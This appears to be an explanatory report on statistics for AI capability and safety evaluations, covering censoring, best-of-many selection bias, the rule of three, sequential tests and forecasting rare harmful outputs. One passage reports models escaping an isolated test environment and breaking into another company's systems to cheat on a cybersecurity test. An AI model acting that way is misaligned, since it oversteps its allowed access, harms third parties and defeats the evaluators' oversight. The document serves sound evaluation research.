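Two imaginary Italians illustrate truncation and censoring with a threshold of 107. Anna turned 107 at the start of 2007 and died in the middle of 2010. She is in the data only because she was still alive in 2009, at 109. The data are truncated because women who turned 107 on the same day but died at 108 are missing, with no record of how many there were. Bianca turned 107 at the start of 2014 and was still alive when collection ended two years later. Her lifetime is censored because the data show only that she reached 109.

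The correction is to use each person's probability given that the frame could include them. Let x be the time someone lived past the threshold, a the value of x at which observation of that person began, and b the value at which it ended. F(x) is again the probability of a lifetime no longer than x, f(x) is its density and S(x) = 1 − F(x). In the Italian data, someone who died contributes the first of these terms to the likelihood, and someone still alive at the end contributes the second:

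$$\frac{f(x)}{S(a)}, \qquad \frac{S(b)}{S(a)}.$$

The French data and the IDL include only people who died within the collection period. Each of them contributes

$$\frac{f(x)}{F(b) - F(a)}.$$

If the hazard is constant, the corrected estimate for data like the Italian ones is very simple:

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\text{total years observed past the threshold}}{\text{number of deaths}}.$$

Anna adds a year and a half and one death. Bianca adds two years and no death.

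Ignoring the frame causes two errors. Counting Anna's two years before 2009 makes lives look longer, and counting Bianca as dead makes them look shorter. Among Italians past 107 the second error was larger, so Belzile and colleagues got an average survival of 1.25 years without the corrections and 1.45 years with them. The effect on estimated survival grows with age, and a person aged 107 is about five times as likely to reach 122 under the corrected figure as under the uncorrected one.

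Data that contain only deaths have another bias when more people reach the threshold every year, because recent arrivals appear only if they died quickly. Belzile and colleagues give a general formula for this effect in their 2021 review. If the hazard is constant and the number of arrivals grows at a continuous rate g, the formula implies that the uncorrected average survival time past the threshold tends towards 1/(1/σ + g), where σ is the true average. With a true average of 1.4 years and growth of 7% a year, the uncorrected average would be about 1.28 years.

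Some researchers try to avoid censoring by keeping only birth years whose members have all died. The review points out that this is a hidden form of truncation, because it excludes a whole birth year if one member is still alive. The selection therefore depends on the lifetimes it is supposed to sample fairly.

### Lists of record-holders

These corrections require a known rule for which cases enter the sample. For most countries, the IDL's rule is to include people who died past age 110 within a stated period. According to Rootzén and Zholud, the IDL's researchers put equal effort into checking younger and older cases.

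The Gerontology Research Group (GRG) also publishes a list of people with verified ages above 110. The list has no specified rule for inclusion, and someone who reaches 117 is more likely to attract attention than someone who dies at 110. For this reason, Belzile and colleagues call the list "unsuitable for statistical analysis" in their 2021 review.

Suppose the people on such a list lived two years past 110 on average, and their years past 110 follow an exponential distribution. The true average could be two years, if the list is complete, or 1.4 years, if the chance of getting on the list rises by 24% with each year of age. The listed ages would have the same distribution in both cases, so a longer list wouldn't tell them apart.

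This ambiguity affects the dispute about a lifespan limit. Rootzén and Zholud found that a constant risk of death fits the IDL but not the GRG list. Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, treat the GRG result as evidence against a constant risk because that list covers more countries and years. But a list that over-represents the oldest cases could appear inconsistent with a constant risk even if the true risk were constant.

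A list of record-holders can still give a lower bound on any limit to lifespan. If the highest age on the list is genuine, the limit can't be below it, however that person got on the list.

### A limit read from yearly records

Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, started with 534 people who had lived past 110 in France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Their main analysis kept only the oldest person to die in each year from 1968 to 2006. These maximum ages rose by 0.15 years per year before 1995 and fell by 0.28 years per year afterwards, although the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They concluded that the maximum had levelled off at about 115, and estimated the chance of anyone dying past 125 in a given year at less than one in 10,000.

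As Rootzén and Zholud objected, the yearly maximum depends on how many deaths the database recorded that year. If n people live past a threshold and the hazard is constant, the average age of the last survivor is easy to work out. With n people alive, the first death comes after σ/n years on average, the next after a further σ/(n − 1), and so on until the last survivor, who lives another σ years. The oldest of them therefore passes the threshold by an average of

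$$\sigma\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Rootzén and Zholud estimated σ = 1.35 years for these four countries. With that value, the expected maximum age at death is 113.1 years when the database contains 5 deaths and 115.6 years when it contains 35.

Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, traced the fall in numbers to the database, which stopped covering France and the United States after 2003. Those two countries were home to 62% of the verified people past 110 who were alive in 2007. Dong and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GRG data, but Newman and Easteal could reproduce those figures only from a list of people who had held the title of world's oldest person, with every death in May and June removed. The actual yearly maxima in the GRG data did decline significantly after 1995, but the decline was no longer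 significant when Newman and Easteal removed Jeanne Calment.

Calment died in 1997, near the start of the supposed decline. In *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017) calculated that the decline would have become a rise if she had died at the same age in 2004. They also objected that Dong and colleagues had picked 1995 by looking at the graph and then used the same data to test for a break there. The two regression lines used data from just 21 and 12 people.

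Other critics applied the same method to the Olympic long jump, Medical News Today reported in 2017. They split the results at 1991, the year of the last world record, and found that distances improved before it and declined after it. Without the split, the winning distances increased significantly, with no later decline. Jan Vijg, the lifespan study's senior author, replied that the long jump has a mechanical limit, much as lifespan has a biological one.

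Milholland and colleagues defended the break by looking at each country separately. The trend in the maxima went from +0.2 to −0.3 years per year in France and from +0.7 to +0.2 in England and Wales. The maxima kept rising in the United States, and Japan had no data from before 1995. These trends are based on even fewer people than the pooled ones, and the French series includes Calment. The formula predicts that seven times as many deaths raise the expected maximum by only 2.5 years. This explains why the maxima changed much less than the number of deaths, which jumped from 5 to 35 in the early 1990s, though Milholland and colleagues took that difference as a reason to doubt that the number of deaths could explain the maxima.

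Their other argument is stronger. They say that they never meant an age at which death is certain, and propose the term "effective limit" for an age that people have less than a chosen small chance ε of passing. If N people pass the threshold u and the hazard is constant, the chance that any of them passes the effective limit is ε when the limit is about

$$u + \sigma \ln\frac{N}{\epsilon}.$$

For 42 deaths a year, the highest number in the data, and ε = 1/10,000, the effective limit is 127.5 years. Dong and colleagues' figure of 125 is therefore roughly what one would expect even if lifespan had no limit. An effective limit is useful for planning, but it rises by about 0.7σ every time N doubles. An effective ceiling for an AI model would likewise mean little without a stated number of attempts.

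A long-standing record is also weak evidence for a limit. In *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, Medford and Vaupel (2019) used the fact that each year's chance of a new record equals that year's share of all cases so far, if the distribution of lifetimes never changes. The GRG list grew by 6.8% a year, so the chance settles at about 6.3% a year. This model predicted about 8 records by 2014, and there had been 10. It gave Calment's record a 25% chance of lasting as long as it had. By the same rule, if the number of attempts on an AI benchmark doubled every year, about half of all years would bring a new record even if no model improved.

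### The best of an unknown number of attempts

AI developers often publish only their best result, so the number of attempts matters as much as it does for yearly maxima. Suppose a model's exceedances follow an exponential distribution with scale σ. By the formula for the last survivor, the best of 10 runs past the threshold is on average 2.93σ above it, and the best of 100 is 5.19σ above it. If a developer made 10 such runs with an old model and 100 with a new one, the new model's expected best exceedance would be 77% larger even if the two models were identical.

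An evaluator who knows the number of attempts can correct for it. Dividing the best of 100 exceedances by 5.19 gives an estimate of σ with a standard error of about 25%, roughly as accurate as an estimate from 16 complete results. This works only if the distribution is exponential, because a single number is not enough to estimate the shape γ as well.

If the number is unknown, no correction is possible. Suppose a developer reports a best result 5.19 points above the threshold. The table shows what this would imply for three different numbers of attempts:

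| Attempts past the threshold | Estimated σ | Expected best of a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 10.0 |

If the policy level is 20 points above the threshold, the first row suggests that a persistent attacker would pass it, and the other two suggest this is unlikely. A single best result also cannot show whether a ceiling exists. The best result averages 3.85σ both for 26 attempts by a model with no ceiling and for 1,000 attempts by a model with a ceiling at 5σ.

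Public leaderboards have had this problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies had tested many variants privately and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time per company.

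LMArena, the site's operator, disagreed about the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the gain from choosing among 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said that any developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

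How much choosing the best variant inflates its score depends mostly on how many votes the score is based on. If all variants are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the best of 27 is about 2s too high on average, and the best of 50 about 2.25s. LMArena's 11 points therefore correspond to an s of about 5. In an example LMArena cites, the same model scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of 27 and about 20 points. If these are 95% margins, s is between 10 and 14, and the best of 27 such scores would be 20 to 28 points too high. New votes remove the bias because they played no part in choosing the variant.

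Benchmarks with fixed questions have the same bias, known as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates it by resampling, and in one case lowers a winning score by 0.9 percentage points to 78.3%. Nobody outside the company can make this correction for variants whose results it never published.

The winner's curse affects average scores, because luck can push a measured average above the true one. A single successful run has no such bias, because a ceiling has to cover lucky runs too. Publishing only the best run therefore still gives a valid lower bound, but it leaves out the information needed to claim a ceiling.

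### Budgets and selected tasks

A run that reaches its token or time limit while still making progress is censored, like Bianca's lifetime. Suppose exceedances are exponential with σ = 1, and the budget stops every run that gets 1.5 above the threshold. About 22% of the runs will reach that point. In a large sample, the estimate of σ depends on what the evaluator does with them:

| Treatment of the stopped runs | Estimated σ |
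|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.57 |
| Count them as having ended at 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Treat them as censored at 1.5 | 1.00 |

Leaving out unfinished runs would make a result 10 above the threshold look about 2,000 times rarer than it is. Keeping only the tasks on which every run finished would cause a similar error, because a single long, unfinished run would remove a whole task. Studies of human lifespan have the same problem if they include only birth years in which everyone has died.

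Whether a stopped run counts as censored depends on the claim. If the claim is only about runs with exactly this budget, the level a run had reached when the budget ran out is its complete result, and any ceiling the budget creates is real for those runs. But if the claim also covers an attacker with ten times the budget, the evaluator has to treat the stopped runs as censored.

The correction for censoring also assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how the run would have continued. That was true in Italy, where the end of the collection period had no connection with anyone's health. It may be false for a token limit, because a model stuck repeating the same steps uses up tokens without making progress. If the stopped runs were about to fail, treating them as typical would make the estimate of σ too large.

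An evaluator can check this by giving a larger budget to a random selection of the stopped runs. Extending only the runs that look promising would bias the sample, unless the evaluator follows a fixed rule, such as extending every run that reaches level a. Under that rule, the part of each run after level a contributes f(x)/S(a), as Anna's life after 2009 does.

Choosing tasks because an earlier model failed them creates a different kind of selected sample. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, and benchmark designers keep the 500 or so that it failed on its first attempt. Its score on those tasks is 0% by construction. On a second attempt it would solve about 250, so its score would rise to 50% without any change in the model.

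The failures that put tasks into the benchmark therefore can't count as evidence for a ceiling. The evaluator needs new runs, even of the earlier model. The selection also excludes the hardest tasks that the earlier model solved, and those results bear most on its ceiling. New runs on the remaining tasks don't replace those results, so a ceiling claim should cover only tasks chosen in the same way.

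### False successes and broken tasks

A model may succeed on a test because it saw the answers during training, found a way to cheat, or benefited from a grading error. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an extreme case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test of cybersecurity skills, models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

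False successes make up a growing share of apparent successes as the level rises, much as false ages do among the oldest people. Suppose one run in 1,000 produces a false success at any level. The false share of apparent successes is then 1% where the model truly succeeds in one run out of 10, and 91% where it truly succeeds in one run out of 10,000. One false success can push up the estimated ceiling, as a single false record age can.

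Evaluators therefore need to check the highest results most carefully, but they should check failures as thoroughly as successes. If they investigate every surprising success and accept every failure, they will remove the errors that raise the apparent ceiling and keep the ones that lower it. If they can't check everything, a random sample of the lower results can be enough. Britain's statistics office did something similar with people past 105 in England and Wales, according to the 2021 review by Belzile and colleagues. It checked all the men's ages and every age above 109, but only a stratified sample of the rest.

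Removing a run because the model cheated can also be a mistake. The OpenAI models' test scores did not measure the skills the test was designed for, but the break-in exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which is strong evidence of cybersecurity skill. A claim about the ceiling on that skill would be misleading if it left out the break-in.

Broken tasks have the opposite effect of false successes, because they create ceilings that have nothing to do with the model. If 20 out of 1,000 tasks are impossible, no model can honestly score above 98%. CSIS mentions that OpenAI accidentally gave models impossible tasks during training, some weeks before the break-in.

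Keeping only the tasks that an earlier model failed makes this much worse. If that model solved 90% of the sound tasks, 98 sound tasks and 20 broken ones remain, and the highest possible score is 83%. If it solved 99%, only about 10 sound tasks remain, and no model can score above 33%. If designers keep filtering a benchmark this way, scores could stop rising while models continue to improve.

If a longer task contains a broken step that no system can complete, many runs may stop at the same level. For example, if exceedances are exponential and the broken step is 2σ above the threshold, about 14% of them will end at exactly that level. In the generalized Pareto model, by contrast, results become increasingly rare near a true ceiling as long as γ is above −1. A cluster of runs at the highest observed level is therefore a reason to suspect a broken step, a budget limit or a maximum score.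 Evaluators can test for a broken step by having an expert or a reference program attempt the task. If the step is broken, the runs that stopped there are censored, and evaluators can analyse them like runs that reached a budget limit.

### What an evaluator has to record

To make these corrections, an evaluator needs a record of:

- how each task entered the test, including which models' failures helped to select it and how many attempts they had
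- every run that anyone started, including crashed, abandoned and repeated ones
- every variant of the model, prompt and tools that the developer tried, whether or not it published the result
- the budget of each run, and the rule for any extension
- the level each run reached and why it stopped there, for example because the model gave up, the budget ran out or the test software failed
- which successes and failures somebody checked, how that person chose them and what the check found

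Good data can be unusable if the record of how it was collected has gaps. The International Database on Longevity (IDL) held verified ages for Americans who died after 1999, but it had collected them under a different rule from the earlier ones. Rootzén and Zholud could in principle have corrected for that rule, but the database didn't describe it in enough detail, so they had to leave these people out.

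## How many failures in a row show that success is rare?

Many evaluations record only whether each run succeeded. Without graded results there are no exceedances to fit, so these evaluations can support at most a claim about the success rate. The sample size needed for that claim is easy to calculate exactly.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a success rate of p or higher. If the rate is exactly p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and at a higher rate it is smaller still. To keep the risk of a wrong claim at 5% or less, the evaluator needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

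$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a rate of 1% this gives Kaur's figure of 299 straight failures, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So n straight failures rule out success rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, which doctors call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients with a procedure without a disastrous complication. With 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%.

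Cutting the risk of a wrong claim from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more runs. It replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 4.6, so ruling out a success rate of 1% or more takes 459 runs instead of 299. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. These numbers are minimums, because repeated attempts at the same tasks count as fewer independent runs.

### When some runs succeed

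The upper bound in the earlier coin example is known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, after two statisticians. For k successes in n runs, it is the value of p that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the true rate were 2%, 21% of evaluations of this size would find four or fewer such responses. If it were 3%, only 3% of evaluations would. The probability of finding four or fewer is 5% when the true rate is 2.8%, so 2.8% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side and runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

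The usual error bars, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 0.03% to 2.41%, so both ends are too low. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the error bars have no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using such error bars for small evaluations.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the 4 out of 328 is a share of prompts, not of responses. A user receives one response at a time, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't include enough information to calculate the rate per response.

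An evaluator who expects a few successes can plan enough runs to allow for them. The table shows how many runs it takes to rule out a 1% success rate for each number of successes allowed. The last column shows the highest true success rate at which the plan has an 80% chance of working.

| Successes allowed | Runs | True rate for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.24% |
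| 4 | 913 | 0.34% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 0.51% |

The plan with 299 runs is the shortest, but it reliably confirms the claim only when the model's success rate is far below the limit. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% is below the limit, but it would fail all 299 runs only 22% of the time.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) derives exact one-sided tests of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold, along with their power curves. The paper applies these to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. An evaluation with fewer than 299 runs cannot rule out a success rate of 1% even if every run fails, so its power at that threshold is zero whatever the model's true rate.

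### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur's measure of a clean result is the likelihood ratio between two stated rates. Let p be the rate that would be unacceptable and rp a lower, acceptable one. The ratio for n failures in a row is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

runs are needed to bring it down to a target τ. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, cutting the odds of the unacceptable rate to a tenth takes 458 runs at p = 1% and 4,602 at p = 0.1%. Telling 1% from zero is easier than telling it from 0.5%, and would take only 230.

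Kaur sets the target τ at 1/(L × O), where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If a regulator thinks the odds are even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, τ is 0.01. Meeting that target takes 915 clean runs at p = 1% and 92,097 at p = 0.01%.

Those prior odds have to come from outside the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information to set them, because priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates. After 299 failures, for example, two common priors of this kind give average success rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

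For any fixed budget, a clean benchmark cannot reach the target if the success rate is below a certain boundary. If the budget is at most 100,000 prompts and the target is only to halve the odds, Kaur puts this boundary at about one success in 72,000 attempts. For the regulator above, it would be about one in 11,000. Below the boundary, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. However, the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and a budget ten times as large would make the boundary ten times lower.

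Kaur also compared eight public evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, against these requirements. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and one on the largest suite gives 0.14%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time and on the largest suite 12% of the time. Kaur assumed the harm rates, so the audit concerns only the size of the suites. Some of the suites don't measure harmful output. For example, XSTest, the smallest, checks whether models refuse safe requests.

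Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. Both results favour a lower rate. A model with a rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.5% should produce between two and three, so a single harmful output is also evidence for the lower rate. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean benchmark can outweigh a demonstration that the model is capable of something.

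### Better tests instead of more prompts

More prompts are an expensive way to get evidence if each one would rarely succeed even against a dangerous model. Kaur therefore rewrites the ratio in terms of the whole testing procedure. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure elicits the harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After n clean repetitions the ratio is

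$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose an expert's campaign of attacks has a 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerous model (q₁ = 0.9) and a 10% chance against an acceptable one (q₀ = 0.1). If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all of them unsuccessful, to lower the odds as much if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of success against the dangerous model and a 0.05% chance against the acceptable one.

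A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a clean campaign strong evidence; q₀ must also be low. If q₀ were 0.85 instead of 0.1, a clean campaign would cut the odds by only a third, and five clean campaigns together would cut them by less than a single one does when q₀ is 0.1. In tests of a difficult skill, q₀ is usually close to zero because a model without the skill will hardly ever pass by luck, so the strength of a clean result depends almost entirely on q₁.

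To measure q₁, evaluators need to try the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Evaluators also need to run enough campaigns against the control to estimate q₁ precisely. If the procedure works in 9 out of 10 campaigns, the exact lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. If the new model had the capability, two failed campaigns in a row would have a 1% chance under the best estimate of q₁, but a 15% chance under the lower bound.

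Evaluators also have to count each campaign, rather than each prompt, as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has made one trial. A second independent trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed.

### Stopping early

Extending a test from 299 runs to 473 after one success raises the risk of wrongly ruling out a success rate of 1%, even though one success would rule it out in a test planned for 473 runs. A model with a 1% rate has a 5.0% chance of no successes in 299 runs and a 2.6% chance of exactly one in those runs and none in the next 174, so the total risk is 7.6%. If the evaluator would also extend the test to 628 runs after a second success, the risk is 9.3%.

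A sequential test avoids this problem. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and chooses a success rate well below the 1% limit, say 0.1%. After each run, they multiply the score by the probability of the result at a 0.1% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A failure multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the evaluator continues. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes the general rule, Ville's inequality, which sets the required score at 1 divided by the accepted risk.

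The score reaches 20 after 332 straight failures, and each success adds about 254 to the number of failures needed. If the true rate is below about 0.39%, the score tends to grow, so the evaluator can eventually make the claim. Choosing a rate of zero instead of 0.1% would lower the 332 to 299, but a single success would then reduce the score to zero permanently.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a procedure of this type, the sequential probability ratio test. They report that when the capability is truly absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed plan with the same guarantees. In the example above, 332 runs are 30% fewer than the 473 of a fixed plan that tolerates one success. No test, sequential or fixed, can keep to the 5% risk and rule out a 1% success rate after fewer than 299 clean runs, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% fails 298 times in a row slightly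 more than 5% of the time.

Other stopping rules aim for a precise estimate rather than evidence that success is rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once the interval around a score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores. The tool was set to accept an interval 5 percentage points wide, which doesn't help someone who needs to rule out a success rate of 1%.

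Pilditch guards against stopping before a rare success appears. When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. Under a uniform prior, this would raise the number of consecutive failures needed to stop from about 80 to about 420. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because their lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

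Testers can also use sequential tests when they choose each prompt based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) does this to establish whether an AI system has any failure modes. The test can show that a problem exists, but when it finds none, the evaluator still needs a separate bound on how often problems occur.

### Several capabilities at once

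Suppose an evaluator tests ten capabilities with 299 runs each, and announces that success is rare for every capability with no successes. If the model's true success rate is 1% for all ten, the chance that at least one of them has no successes by luck is 40%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The first, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of capabilities. Each of the ten then gets a risk of 0.5%, which takes 528 clean runs instead of 299. For a hundred capabilities, it takes only 757, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of capabilities. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends this correction for experiments that track many metrics. More powerful methods exist, but this one gives a valid confidence interval for every metric, and anyone can check the sample size calculation.

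The second correction, named after Simes, orders the ten p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is within its limit, success is rare for at least one capability. A stepwise version can identify which ones if the ten tests are independent. If every run fails for all ten capabilities, 299 runs for each are enough. If the evaluator has to give up on showing that success is rare for one capability, the other nine need 368 failures in a row each.

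Adding up separate bounds makes the opposite error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. With 300 clean runs for each of ten harms, the bound on each harm is 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But if the ten rates added up to S, the chance that all 3,000 runs would be clean is about e^(−300S), which is 5% when S is 1%. The same data therefore support a bound of 1% on the total.

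### A thousand successes in a million

Three thousand failures in a row support the claim that a model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of runs. But the true rate could still be just below that, which would produce about 1,000 successes in a million runs. An evaluator would need about 58 million failures in a row to be confident that an attacker who makes a million attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. Even that would not support a ceiling claim, which covers any number of attempts.

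There is little reason to assume that a rate is exactly zero when no run has succeeded. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer can be calculated. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards harmful answers that ordinary sampling would miss, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the ones they find. The probability of harm for that prompt is certain to be at least this total, if the classifier that labels answers as harmful is right. This method can show that harm is possible even if its probability is far too small for sampling to reveal.

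Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a more general limit in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. Random sampling can establish a model's average performance on a known distribution of tasks without any assumptions about how the model works. It generally cannot establish that the model follows a rule in every case, because all the exceptions may be among the untested tasks. If there are 2ⁿ possible tasks and M exceptions, finding out that exceptions exist can take on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries. For tasks defined by 40 yes-or-no choices, with 1,000 exceptions, that is about a billion queries.

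Wu and colleagues conclude that a stronger guarantee needs some known structure that connects the model to the tasks. For a ceiling claim, the shape of the tail in graded results could supply that structure.

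## Can the tail of a model's results be extrapolated beyond what was tested?

Evaluators can forecast rare results at 100 or more times the tested scale, often to within a factor of ten. They have to assume a shape for the tail, and most methods now used for AI models assume either that a ceiling exists or that none does. Forecasts from these methods can support claims about rates but can't test whether a ceiling exists.

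### Forecasting the worst query

A language model may behave well in a test of 1,000 queries and still produce something dangerous among the millions it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst query of a large deployment from a small test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
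2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. This gives a graded result even for queries that have never produced the behaviour.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ and a is negative.
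5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

If Q(n) is the forecast probability, the straight line implies

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-1/|a|},$$

where C is a constant. For example, suppose the line puts the one-in-100 query at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

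A straight line in step 4 means that high scores follow an exponential distribution, so γ = 0. The method therefore assumes that the probability has no ceiling below 1. In the example, the forecast passes 50% at about 2.4 billion queries. Jones and colleagues justify the assumption partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. They also note that extreme value theory allows two other types of tail, and suggest testing the fit of each type in future work.

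Their main trial used two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models behind them. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The team measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query, which takes a single calculation instead of repeated sampling. These were the average errors when the deployment was about 100 times as large as the test:

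| Test queries | Deployment queries | Average error, in powers of ten | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 140 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1.84 | 69 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 1.71 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 16 |

The method always uses the ten highest scores, but the top ten of 1,000 lie further out in the tail than the top ten of 100. The errors shrink as the threshold rises, as one would expect if the straight line holds only far out in the tail.

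When the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error for nearly the same numbers of queries was 1.2 powers of ten, so the other 14% missed by more than two powers of ten on average.

Forecasts were more accurate for behaviours that are less rare. In a smaller trial, the team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained useful information. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. In another trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The average error was only 0.06 powers of ten. But when the team averaged over groups of questions, a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did about as well.

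The forecasts tended to be too high. The highest score among n queries exceeds the one-in-n level 63% of the time, so perfect forecasts of that level would be too low that often. The actual forecasts were too low in only 34% of deployments in the main trial and 24% for the multiple-choice questions, where the share mostly fell as the forecasts reached further. A tail that bends down towards a ceiling would produce this pattern. The fitting method can also produce it, so the overestimates are not evidence of a ceiling. If an analyst treats the highest of m scores as the one-in-m level, the second highest as the two-in-m level and so on, a line through the top ten makes the forecast grow at least a fifth too fast on average, even when the tail is exactly exponential.

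### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The second step is expensive if the behaviour is rare, because plain sampling needs many times 1/p answers to estimate p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If the modified version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate of p from k answers is

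$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{modified}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The estimate is right on average, but if the modified version rarely gives some type of harmful answer that the original can give, most estimates will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

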